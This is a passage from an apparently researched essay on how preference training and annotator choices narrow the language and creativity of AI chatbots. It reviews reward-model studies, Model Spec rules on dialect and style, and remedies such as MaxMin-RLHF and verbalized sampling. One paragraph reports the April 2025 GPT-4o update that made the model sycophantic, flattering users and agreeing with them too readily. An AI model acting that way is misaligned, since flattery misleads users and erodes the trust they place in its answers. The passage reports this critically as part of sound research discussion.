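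The researchers then trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and professional writers' edited versions of them. The best model agreed with 74% of the judgements. In a separate test, nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, or 72% when its scores for the two texts were more than a point apart. A reward model can therefore learn some of what trained writers like from even a fairly small set of edits.

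Reward models can also learn the preferences of a wider public. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories, labelled by which story people preferred. On 2,480 new pairs, they predicted the preferred story 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training. A reward model in *UniCreative* (2026), which writes a critique before choosing between two texts, reached 80.7% agreement. But if Reddit readers like conventional stories, a more accurate reward model would favour those stories more reliably.

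These scores may also depend on simple clues, such as spelling mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) removed such clues from 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, so that both texts in a pair were grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length. Standard reward models, which output a score without reasoning, matched people's preferences in only 52.7% of pairs. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first did so in 81.8%. Both kinds were much more accurate in some genres than in others.

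The 52.7% figure supports part of Hua and Raley's argument. A reward model that relies mainly on spotting errors might well treat deliberate rule-breaking as another error. The 81.8% figure counts against their broader claim that no such procedure can judge writing. But neither figure shows how reward models treat rule-breaking, because a dataset that accepts only grammatical texts would exclude a phrase like "pretty how town".

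### Different models, similar ideas

Hua and Raley also draw on *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), in which Wenger and Kenett gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. One test asked for unusual uses for a common object such as a fork, another for a chain of up to 20 associated words, and the third for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The main comparison used seven models from different companies.

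The models' individual answers were about as original as people's. The models scored slightly higher on two tests, and people scored higher on word association. But the models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. The table shows the average embedding distance between two respondents' answers, where 0 means the same content.

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
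| Word association | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The gap remained when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses for an object, with models scoring 0.708 and people 0.850, so phrasing alone doesn't explain it. Five Llama models were about as varied as one would expect five unrelated models to be, so switching to another company's chatbot may not bring many new ideas.

The published figures show that telling the models to be original widened the range of their answers, although Hua and Raley say it did not. On the object test, a prompt that asked for bold, original answers and offered $200 for the highest score raised the distance from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about two fifths of the gap between models and people. A prompt that asked for bland, unoriginal answers also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the increase may come from any change of prompt. *IDEAFix* (2026)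 found a similar limit to prompting. Some prompts made single ideas more novel, but different models kept proposing similar ones, often involving digital technology.

Wenger and Kenett tested only finished assistants, so their results can't show that annotators made the models alike. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger suggests another cause: companies train their models on the same internet text.

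*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used 25 measures of content and form, and found that current models tend to say similar things in different words. It also found that embeddings of whole answers capture little about form. Between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike, but the models did not become more like one another. Their habits of style and structure appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then changed some of these habits without making them all uniform.

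### Invention on request

Hua and Raley accept that current models can invent words and write whimsically more fluently than GPT-2 could. They complain that users now have to ask for this, whereas GPT-2 produced oddities without being asked. For many purposes the change is an improvement, since someone who asks why their glasses fog up wants a plain explanation. When people do ask for invention, the results can be ambitious. The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* describes a 1,172-word story about AI and grief that an unreleased OpenAI model wrote when Sam Altman asked for metafiction (fiction about fiction). Readers disagreed about how good it was.

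Asking for unusual writing can also produce a new convention. Hua and Raley describe Unslop, a 2026 contest that offered $10,000 for the best AI fiction without human editing. Entrants gave their models lists of styles to avoid, generated many drafts and selected the best. According to the entrants, the stories shared a clean, restrained style like that of a writing workshop. This narrowing came at least partly from the entrants' instructions and choices, so it could happen even with a model that had lost nothing in preference training.

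Base models, which have had no preference training, don't reliably produce inventive writing either. Hua and Raley call them "wild and dull". In a horror story they discuss, which GPT-2 wrote from a Reddit writing prompt, a character twice "answered her own question". They read this as an accidental description of how a language model works, since it generates each word from the words before it. They admit that the story wouldn't rate as good writing under any scoring guide, but say it is valuable because it gives readers reasons to return to it. An annotator who reads two answers once and picks one would probably miss that value, even with excellent taste.

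## How does preferred language differ from helpful and safe language?

Developers say they want chatbots to be helpful and safe, and neither aim obviously requires a particular dialect or style. But annotators compare whole answers, so they can reward an answer's dialect or style as well as its helpfulness and safety. The loss of variety could therefore result from their preferences even if helpfulness and safety didn't require it.

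### The instructions for InstructGPT

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's annotators to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpful answers, for example, used clear language, addressed the question the user meant to ask, and didn't ramble. They also suited readers in different countries, for whom "football" may not mean American football. Truthful answers did not mislead, and harmless ones treated people kindly and avoided biased language about particular groups. None of OpenAI's examples concerned grammar, dialect or formality.

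The standard and African American English answers about foggy glasses both meet these criteria. They might differ only in clarity, which depends on the reader. Someone who grew up speaking African American English may find both equally clear, while someone learning English in Seoul may struggle with the answer in that dialect.

For borderline cases, OpenAI also gave annotators this question: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". Many people expect customer service staff to sound polite and fairly formal, so the question brings in workplace norms. It also concerns the annotator's preference, which may differ from the user's. An annotator could follow these instructions carefully and still reject the dialect answer purely on taste.

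That wording comes from the final evaluations of the models, for which OpenAI told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most tasks. Earlier, when annotators were producing the training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. So the "better" answer in the training data was not always the one annotators would have chosen under the later instructions.

### Current rules on style

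OpenAI later published much more detailed rules in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked for clear, well-organised answers with "correct spelling, grammar, and punctuation". An annotator who rejected the dialect answer could have cited that line, although African American English has its own rules of correct grammar. OpenAI also wanted the model to use a professional tone by default, so that a user could show the answer to a coworker, teacher or doctor, and to avoid purple prose and clichés unless someone wanted them.

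Users could change the tone by asking, or by writing differently. In one example, a user types only "yooooooooo". OpenAI approved of the reply "Yo! What's up?" and marked "Hello! How can I assist you today?" as too formal. An annotator who always chose the formal reply would have broken the company's rule. The example doesn't show how to handle dialect, though, because a dialect is not just a casual tone, and people also preach and give speeches in African American English.

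In the same document's example of literary rule-breaking, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room. The haiku ignores the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The approved reply praises the poem, mentions the pattern, and adds that modern haiku needn't follow it. OpenAI marked a reply that offered only praise as a violation. It wanted the model to notice the broken rule without treating it as an error. An annotator would have to do the same to judge such a poem well.

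OpenAI replaced these rules on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a Spec reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also retired most of the detailed style guidance, and style should now adapt to what people prefer.

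For dialect, the answer depends largely on whether "people" means each individual user or users in general. A model that adapts to each user could give a speaker of African American English whichever variety they like, while one that adapts to users in general would use the variety most of them prefer. The new guidance on using past conversations and memories suggests that OpenAI has individual users in mind. But under the Spec, the model should also follow relevant social and professional norms, which in many workplaces include using standard English.

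OpenAI cut back its guidance on being curious and loving humanity, which it counted as matters of style. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that they never were. Even people who read such documents closely can disagree about what counts as style.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Claude should also consider standards the user hasn't stated. For example, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes. By the same reasoning, a Nigerian student who asks for this help may not want Claude to turn their Nigerian English into American English.

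By default, Claude replies in the user's language, even if the business running the service uses another one. This default may or may not extend to varieties of English. If it does, Claude would answer a message in African American English in the same variety, which some of its speakers may not want.

These documents record intentions, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Publishing the intentions is still useful. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives fairness as one of the company's reasons for doing so, because people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does. For example, a dialect speaker who always gets replies in standard English could check whether that is a policy or an accident of training.

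### When form stands in for substance

When annotators choose the response they prefer overall, they judge accuracy, tone, length and wording together. They can easily give wording too much weight when they cannot check the facts.

Suppose an annotator who knows the physics values a correct explanation of foggy glasses at 2 points of reward and standard wording at 0.4. The annotator compares a correct answer in dialect with a standard English answer that wrongly attributes the fog to dust. The dialect answer scores 1.6 points higher, so under the Bradley-Terry model the annotator chooses it about 83% of the time.

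Another annotator is unsure of the physics, so the correct explanation is worth only 0.2 points to them. The wrong answer then leads by 0.2 points, and this annotator picks it about 55% of the time. If a model started out giving each answer half the time and developers trained it only on choices like these, with β = 0.1, it would give the wrong answer about 88% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how a mild preference for standard wording could make a chatbot less accurate, especially when annotators can't check the facts.

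In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and a confident wrong answer below everything else, including no answer. So confidence should raise the score of a right answer and lower the score of a wrong one. An annotator who likes a confident tone but can't tell whether an answer is right will sometimes rank a confident wrong answer highest.

Annotators do take such shortcuts, as Anthropic's workers did with broken web links. But surface features explained little of the variation in PRISM's ratings, so style does not generally outweigh everything else. Style probably matters most when the answers are similar in substance or when the annotator can't judge the substance.

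*SpecEval* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged this, and the company connected the problem to changes meant to make better use of user feedback. The new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Flattery affects an answer's content as well as its wording, so the case is not evidence about grammar, but it shows that users can like answers that the developer considers unhelpful.

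Having people rate several qualities separately can show what an overall preference hides. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers on five scales: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Participants also rated 20.8% of the answers they considered emotionally aware as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. Someone giving such an answer a single overall rating would have to decide how much each quality mattered, and the rating would not show that decision.

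Which groups differed also depended on the quality being rated. Unlike Pei and Jurgens's analysis of offensiveness, this one accounted for each person's own baseline. Men rated answers as less toxic than women did, but the two groups did not differ reliably on helpfulness. People aged 51 to 60 found the answers less helpful than the youngest group did, but those two groups did not differ reliably on toxicity. A company's annotators could therefore judge helpfulness much as its users do but judge safety differently.

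Ali and colleagues did not ask about grammar or dialect, and all the answers were responses to prompts about gender from one model without safety filtering. A similar study of dialect could ask annotators to rate accuracy, clarity and professionalism separately. If they rated the two answers about foggy glasses equally accurate and clear but still preferred the standard one, the developer would know that the preference had little to do with helpfulness.

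### The case for standard English

Developers have good reasons to make standard English the default. Users forward chatbots' answers to colleagues, paste them into reports and read them aloud to relatives, so the developer seldom knows who the final audience will be. Most of these people will have learned some form of standard English at school.

Wording can also affect safety. A nurse who doesn't know African American English might think "he be taking the pills" means he is taking them now, not that he takes them regularly. The standard wording is safer for that nurse, although a fluent speaker of the dialect wouldn't misread the dialect phrase.

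A standard default is also more predictable. To reply in a user's dialect without being asked, a chatbot has to guess the dialect, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 5% of messages are in a certain dialect, and the chatbot recognises 70% of these but mistakes 3% of all other messages for the dialect. Out of 10,000 messages, it would reply in dialect to 350 that were in the dialect and 285 that were not. Nearly half of its dialect replies would be mistakes, even though it rarely misjudged a message.

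Such mistakes could be insulting. In another example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user in traditional clothing asks on video for dinner ideas, and the model infers the user's culture from the clothes and suggests recipes from it. OpenAI marked this as presumptuous and potentially offensive. A chatbot that switches to African American English because a message contains "ain't" would make a similar guess. Even when the guess is right, the result may be a caricature, like many of the GPT-4 imitations that native speakers rated in Fleisig and colleagues' study.

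Standard English is not neutral, however. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a chatbot's choice of words and grammar promotes a view of how people ought to write. They argue that readers may assume the style is correct because the text seems to have no author. They worry that students who rely on chatbots will write in voices very different from their own and gradually lose the ability to put ideas in their own words.

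Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure any effect on students. Part of it would also apply to any default, since a chatbot that answered everyone in Scottish English would be promoting a norm too. The argument is stronger when a chatbot changes a user's own writing. If someone asks it to check the spelling in a letter and it also replaces dialect grammar, it treats the dialect as a mistake, and the user may believe that it is one.

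The reasons for defaulting to standard English also don't justify losing the ability to write anything else. A user who asks for a story narrated in African American English has made it mostly clear what they want. A model that can write only standard English or a caricature is less helpful to that user without being any safer.

### Being understood and being answered

A chatbot needs to understand a user's dialect no matter which variety of English it replies in. This matters for safety because training on scores like those in Mire and colleagues' iPhone PIN example could teach a chatbot to be less careful with dialect speakers. That would be a fault even if all of them wanted answers in standard English.

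Many users may not want replies in their own dialect, judging by the research that Smith and colleagues cite. A developer who made every reply match the user's dialect, intending to respect users' preferences, could therefore be ignoring what many of them want.

People may want standard English from a machine for the same reason they want it in a manual. They may have learned that institutions take standard English more seriously, as Bourdieu's account predicts, or they may dislike bad imitations of other varieties. Oh and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of the imitation matters, although the native speakers in that study compared only versions of their own variety.

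The variety people want may also depend on the task. The same person might want standard English for a tenancy dispute and dialect for a birthday message. Researchers could test this by having fluent speakers write good replies in both varieties for several kinds of task, then asking other speakers which they prefer for each kind. An average over all tasks and speakers would mainly help a developer choose a default.

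### One rejected answer and three roles

Suppose a user asks in African American English why their glasses fog up. An annotator chooses an answer in standard English over one in the user's dialect, calling the dialect answer "unprofessional". Coyne distinguishes three roles an annotator can have, and whether this choice is a mistake depends on which one this annotator has.

If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the annotator is right whenever the designers would have made the same choice. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the designers might have agreed with the annotator because of the line about correct grammar, or they might have wanted the reply to match the user. The designers could overrule the annotator without giving a further reason. Coyne calls worries about representation "simply misplaced" in this case, because annotators who resemble the designers are likely to predict well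 what they want. A narrow pool of annotators is then a problem only if they share a taste that the designers don't have, such as a dislike of dialect picked up at school.

If annotators' judgments are evidence, they may be wrong about the facts. Coyne separates evidence about independent facts, such as the right dose of a medicine, from evidence about what a community believes. The label "unprofessional" is evidence of the second kind because it describes how people react to a piece of writing. The developer has to decide whose reaction matters, perhaps that of office workers in general or of people who write as this user does. A narrow pool of annotators can give the wrong answer however careful they are, just as a poll can if it reaches only one neighbourhood.

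Making the annotator pool representative of the population does not fully solve this problem. If one user in eight speaks the dialect, a representative pool of 40 annotators contains five speakers. If 30% of all such speakers want replies in dialect, an estimate from five of them has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. For a more precise estimate, the developer would need to recruit speakers well beyond their share of the population. Coyne similarly argues that a wide range of annotators matters more than exact proportions when judging harm, because people outside a group may not foresee what will hurt it.

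If annotators have authority, their choices count because of whom they represent. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions people can accept even when they disagree. He argues that its members would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and that the company would have to agree to be bound by their decisions. On this view, a narrow pool has no right to decide, even if a representative one would have rejected the same answer.

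The role also affects what the developer should ask and what to do when annotators disagree. The questions in this table adapt Coyne's examples to the rejected answer.

| Role | A suitable question | When annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Which answer better fits the company's policy on tone? | Treat it as error and take the majority verdict |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people who write like this user find the answer unprofessional? | Keep the percentages, because the division of opinion is what the developer wants to know |
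| Authority | As a representative of the public, should the chatbot be able to answer this way? | Use a fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne leaves most questions of style to the designers. There is no objectively right answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and he thinks the company's rights over its own product leave outsiders with no standing to decide. But he thinks whether a tone is culturally appropriate should be judged using evidence about the community. Whether a chatbot should answer in a dialect is a question of both style and cultural appropriateness.

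A company can reasonably choose standard English as a house style, as newspapers do. But if it rejects dialect as unprofessional, it also makes a claim about how people see dialect, which could be wrong. Because the claim is about how a particular group speaks, members of that group have a stronger case for being consulted than they would if the company were rejecting an excited tone.

Annotators may not know which role they have. OpenAI asked them for helpful, truthful and harmless answers but did not tell them whose standards to apply. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation. Some annotators guess what the company wants, others guess what users want, and others follow their own taste.

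This confusion can also hide who is responsible. If a company selects annotators who agree with its researchers and then describes the annotators' choices as the public's preferences, it appears to have let the public make a decision that it made itself. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". If a dialect speaker complained about the chatbot's English, the company would say that users prefer it that way, even though the preference came from the company.

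AI feedback mixes the roles differently. In Constitutional AI, the designers write the principles and a model applies them, so the model's choices partly reflect the designers' judgement. But as Coyne points out, the model learned what the words in those principles mean from its pretraining text. If it is told to choose the more professional answer, it may reject the one in dialect because "professional" and standard English so often appear together in that text. The designers may never have intended this, and recruiting more varied annotators would not change it.

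## What keeps more linguistic variety, and at what cost?

The remedy depends on where a model lost its variety. Recruiting new annotators can't help if every answer they compare is in the same standard English. If nobody recorded a preference, a new training formula can't use it. Researchers have proposed changing the annotator pool, how training combines people's choices, the training objective, and how people prompt the finished model. They have mostly tested these changes on opinions and story ideas, and none of the tests described here involved dialect.

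### Giving annotators a real choice

The obvious remedy for a narrow pool is to recruit more varied annotators, as PRISM did. But annotators can choose only among the answers a model offers them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how much this limits what they can express. (Lily Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang who led the work on typicality bias.)

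Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers chose three of the answers to express different values, such as respect for religion and tradition or an emphasis on individual autonomy. People's preferences varied widely in every country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and autonomy. This range of values matched only 41% of people's preferences.

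Developers usually get several answers by asking a model the same question several times. On average, only 15% of such sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single request, the figure rose to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

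To test whether this helps training, GPT-4o was given prompts from PRISM and chose the answers that best fitted a particular value, such as tradition. Two Llama models were then trained on its choices. With ordinary sets of answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the originals about half the time, close to chance. With the more varied sets, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Varied answers from one model worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied answers, but not whether people would like the outcome.

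Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people's opinions differ on the same prompt. Such data is expensive to collect. These annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour.

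Dialect phrasings probably also appear too rarely for annotators to choose them often. If a model uses a dialect phrasing in 1% of its answers, only about 4% of sets of four answers will include it. A developer could ask for four answers in different varieties of English, but models often caricature dialects, so fluent speakers might have to write or correct the answers before annotators compare them.

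### Why a wider pool is not enough

Even a varied pool with a real choice can leave a minority with little influence if training averages everyone's votes, as the earlier example of a representative pool showed. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model fitted to a mixed pool approaches the weighted average

P(A beats B) = Σ ηᵤ · Pᵤ(A beats B)

where ηᵤ is the share of group u in the pool and Pᵤ is that group's own probability of preferring A. They also give a minimum for the distance between the shared reward and a minority group's own reward. It is proportional to 1 − ηᵤ, so raising a group's share from 10% to 30% lowers the minimum by only about 22%.

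To test this, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences and trained one reward model on the combined choices. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
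| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when annotators in the minority made up a third of the pool, the reward model predicted their choices no better than chance. Recruiting more of them would have fixed the problem on its own only if it had made the groups nearly equal in size.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose giving each group its own reward model and training the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. The objective becomes

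max over π of [ min over u of E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

where rᵤ is the reward model for group u. Developers seldom know in advance which annotators belong together, so the algorithm, MaxMin-RLHF, also has to find the groups:

1. Choose the number of groups and start a reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable each reward model makes that person's recorded choices, and assign the person to the model with the highest result.
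3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.
5. Have the chatbot answer some prompts, and find the group whose reward model gives the lowest average score.
6. Use reinforcement learning to raise that group's score, with the usual KL penalty, then return to step 5.

Suppose one reward model gives dialect answers a 30% chance of being chosen, another gives them 70%, and an annotator chooses the dialect answer in four out of five pairs. The probability of those choices is 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or about 0.006, under the first model and 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or about 0.072, under the second, so the algorithm assigns the annotator to the second group. It doesn't use race, age or education, which is an advantage because those characteristics often predict people's judgements poorly.

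In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews but did not satisfy the preference for brevity, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Positive sentiment and brevity are compatible, but a sentence can't be in both standard English and a dialect, so the model would have to alternate between them.

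In a larger experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the algorithm sorted 60 simulated annotators into the correct groups after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbot's answers with those of the model it started from. By the minority's standards, the MaxMin chatbot won 56% to 60% of comparisons on three datasets, while a chatbot trained by ordinary RLHF with a ten-to-one pool won 45% to 46%. By the majority's standards, the two did about equally well. The 60 annotators were evenly split between the groups, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary RLHF using an even pool, which produced a chatbot that won 52% to 54% by the minority's standards. With 50 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is roughly seven percentage points, so chance could explain that smaller gap.

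Step 5 also has a weakness, because it compares scores that may not be on the same scale. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores would not change its reward model's predictions of that group's preferences, but it could make another group look worst off. Developers would need to put the scores on a common scale, for example by measuring each group's improvement over the starting model.

Protecting the worst-off group also gives the majority less of what it wants when their preferences conflict. If two groups want opposite phrasings equally strongly, the rule favours an even split even if one group is only 1% of users, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning is expensive.

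### A reward model for each person

Personal reward models avoid forcing one compromise on everybody. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, calculate person i's reward from a set of shared scoring functions:

rᵢ(x, y) = Σ wᵢₖ · φₖ(x, y)

Here φₖ is one of the shared functions and wᵢₖ is how much it counts for that person. One function might respond to length and another to formality, though the functions aren't labeled. Training is designed to find starting weights that adapt well to a new person after a few comparisons, with extra emphasis on people whose preferences are hard to learn. Cai and colleagues report better predictions than earlier methods. But if none of the shared functions distinguishes a dialect from standard English, no choice of weights can represent a preference for that dialect.

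*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that general-purpose reward models fall well short when predicting what a particular user prefers, and that larger models are not reliably better. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a judge that read a description of the user and picked the best of 64 texts. It achieved only 1% to 2% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought, and a judge without the description did no worse. Some methods that learned from the user's own comparisons did much better.

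### Training on the strength of agreement

A less expensive approach keeps a single reward model but tells it how divided people are likely to be. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 70B vote ten times on each pair of answers and turned the votes into a margin:

m = |v − n/2| / (n/2)

Here v is the number of votes for one of the answers and n is the total. A ten-to-zero vote gives a margin of 1, six to four gives 0.2, and an even split gives 0. The reward model then minimises

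−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

so it has to separate the two scores more when the votes agree. This is margin regularisation. It is most useful when only one person has judged each pair, because a single choice doesn't show whether others would agree.

Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 test pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. It stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. The closest thing to a test of wording was a set of 26 pairs in which the two answers paraphrased each other. There the correlation rose only from 0.63 to 0.65, too small a difference to mean much with so few pairs.

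The method would do little to stop training from amplifying a majority's preference. If 60% of annotators choose the standard wording, an ordinary reward model with enough data learns a reward gap of about 0.41, and a margin of 0.2 raises it to about 0.45. The margin also doesn't depend on which answer the simulated votes favour. If a person chose the dialect answer and all ten votes went the other way, the formula would treat the person's choice as unanimous. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that simulated votes may misrepresent groups of users, and that their method still follows the majority.

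### Giving unusual good answers more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed the training objective itself. Their version of DPO minimises

−δ(y_w) · log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)])

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The only addition to ordinary DPO is the weight δ, which measures how much the preferred answer differs from the other answers to the same prompt. It is the average embedding distance to those answers, rescaled so that the lowest weight is 0 and the weights add up to the number of answers.

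Suppose three stories have average distances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 from the other two. Rescaling these distances gives the stories weights of 0, 0.75 and 2.25. A comparison won by the most unusual story then counts three times as much as one won by the second most unusual, and comparisons won by the most typical story don't count.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on more than 400,000 stories that Reddit users had written from shared prompts, treating stories with more upvotes as the preferred ones. They measured how much the stories differed in content and in style, using for style an embedding trained to tell whether the same person wrote two texts. The best model, a Llama model that used both measures, wrote stories nearly as varied as the human ones in content and only slightly less varied in style. A reward model trained on the upvotes scored its stories almost as highly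 as GPT-4o's.

Five of the researchers also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them. They judged the new model's set more varied than GPT-4o's every time, and picked the best story from the new model's set 68% of the time and from GPT-4o's 24% of the time. They judged the new model more varied than ordinary DPO in 62% of comparisons and less varied in 26%, but agreed with one another only slightly more often than by chance. They read summaries of the stories, so they could not judge style.

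Some of the gain over GPT-4o came from the data. Models trained on the same stories with ordinary DPO already produced more varied output than the commercial chatbots, including GPT-4o when the researchers repeatedly asked it for something different. This fits the evidence from Olmo 3 that the source of a model's training examples matters a great deal.

The method needs many answers to each prompt. Quality fell when each prompt had at most four, apparently because too many winning stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight restored the quality but lost some of the variety. The method also depends on readers' taste, since it can emphasise an unusual story only if that story won a comparison. It can't emphasise stories in dialect if readers never upvote them.

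Later work suggests that such methods miss some kinds of sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories still repeated the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training designed to preserve diversity. Measures based on words or embeddings did not detect this repetition. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) further pretrains the base model on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning.

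### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling requires no training. A user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that the most likely reply to an ordinary request is one stereotypical joke, but that asking for a distribution makes a range of jokes the most likely reply. Chatbots asked to name an American state kept choosing a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of pretraining text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines the same gap between the distributions a tuned model can describe and the single answers it gives.

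In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in content as those from direct requests. The table gives average diversity scores across several models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

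Asking only for a list produced between 59% and 89% of the gain. The probabilities seemed to matter more when people rated the variety. On a four-point scale, stories scored 2.74 with direct requests, 2.76 with a list and 3.06 with probabilities.

The best-known result for verbalized sampling comes from poems written by Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1 70B. After DPO, the method kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. This suggests that much of the variety was still available after preference training, though the result covers only one family of models and one task.

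Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that a single request for all the answers produced more varied sets than requests for one or two at a time. But prompting may not recover all the variety lost in tuning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that tuned models still varied much less than base models when prompts asked for ideas first or for several stories at once. Prompting can also be combined with changes to the model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) put some of a base model's original layers back into the tuned version, which made answers to open-ended questions more varied with or without verbalized sampling.

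Asking for too many answers at once made them worse. Even with five answers, the basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions that had the model reason first or continue over several turns avoided this drop in the larger models.

Verbalized sampling is unlikely to restore dialect by itself. If it perfectly reproduced the base model's output distribution, and the base model used a dialect in 1% of its answers, a list of five answers would include the dialect only about 5% of the time. Someone who wants an explanation of foggy glasses in African American English would do better to ask for that dialect directly.

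Results for style are more promising, but there are few of them. When models played people deciding whether to give to charity, verbalized sampling made their variety of words closer to that of real people, but their language was still more complex. *Lost in the Request* (2026) used a variant of the method to reword requests to an email assistant, because single rewrites kept starting with the same stock phrase. It asked for six versions, assigned each a different framing and favoured the openings it had used least. Those extra steps may have contributed more to the variety than the probabilities did.

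### What the tests measured

| Remedy | Main subject of the tests | Tests of linguistic form |
|---|---|---|
| More varied candidate answers | Values | None |
| Protecting the worst-off group | Simulated groups' preferences | Length |
| Personal reward models | Individual preferences | Similarity of wording to a reference text, in one study |
| Margin regularisation | Prompts with several good answers | 26 pairs of paraphrases |
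| Extra weight for unusual answers | Stories | Style, measured automatically |
| Verbalized sampling | Ideas and factual answers | Variety of words and reading difficulty |

Of these remedies, only giving extra weight to unusual answers used a measure of style in training. But a style embedding could detect a change from formal to chatty standard English while the model still wrote no dialect.

Preserving dialect would also require changing the preference for standard English replies that Mire and colleagues found in reward models, but preference training may come too late to fix everything. Yang compared the changes that different texts would make to a base model during pretraining. Two versions of the same reasoning problem, one in standard English and one in African American English, produced less similar changes than two unrelated texts in standard English. If models learn the two varieties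 this separately, a chatbot may need more good dialect text in pretraining before annotators' preferences can make much difference.

### The price of variety

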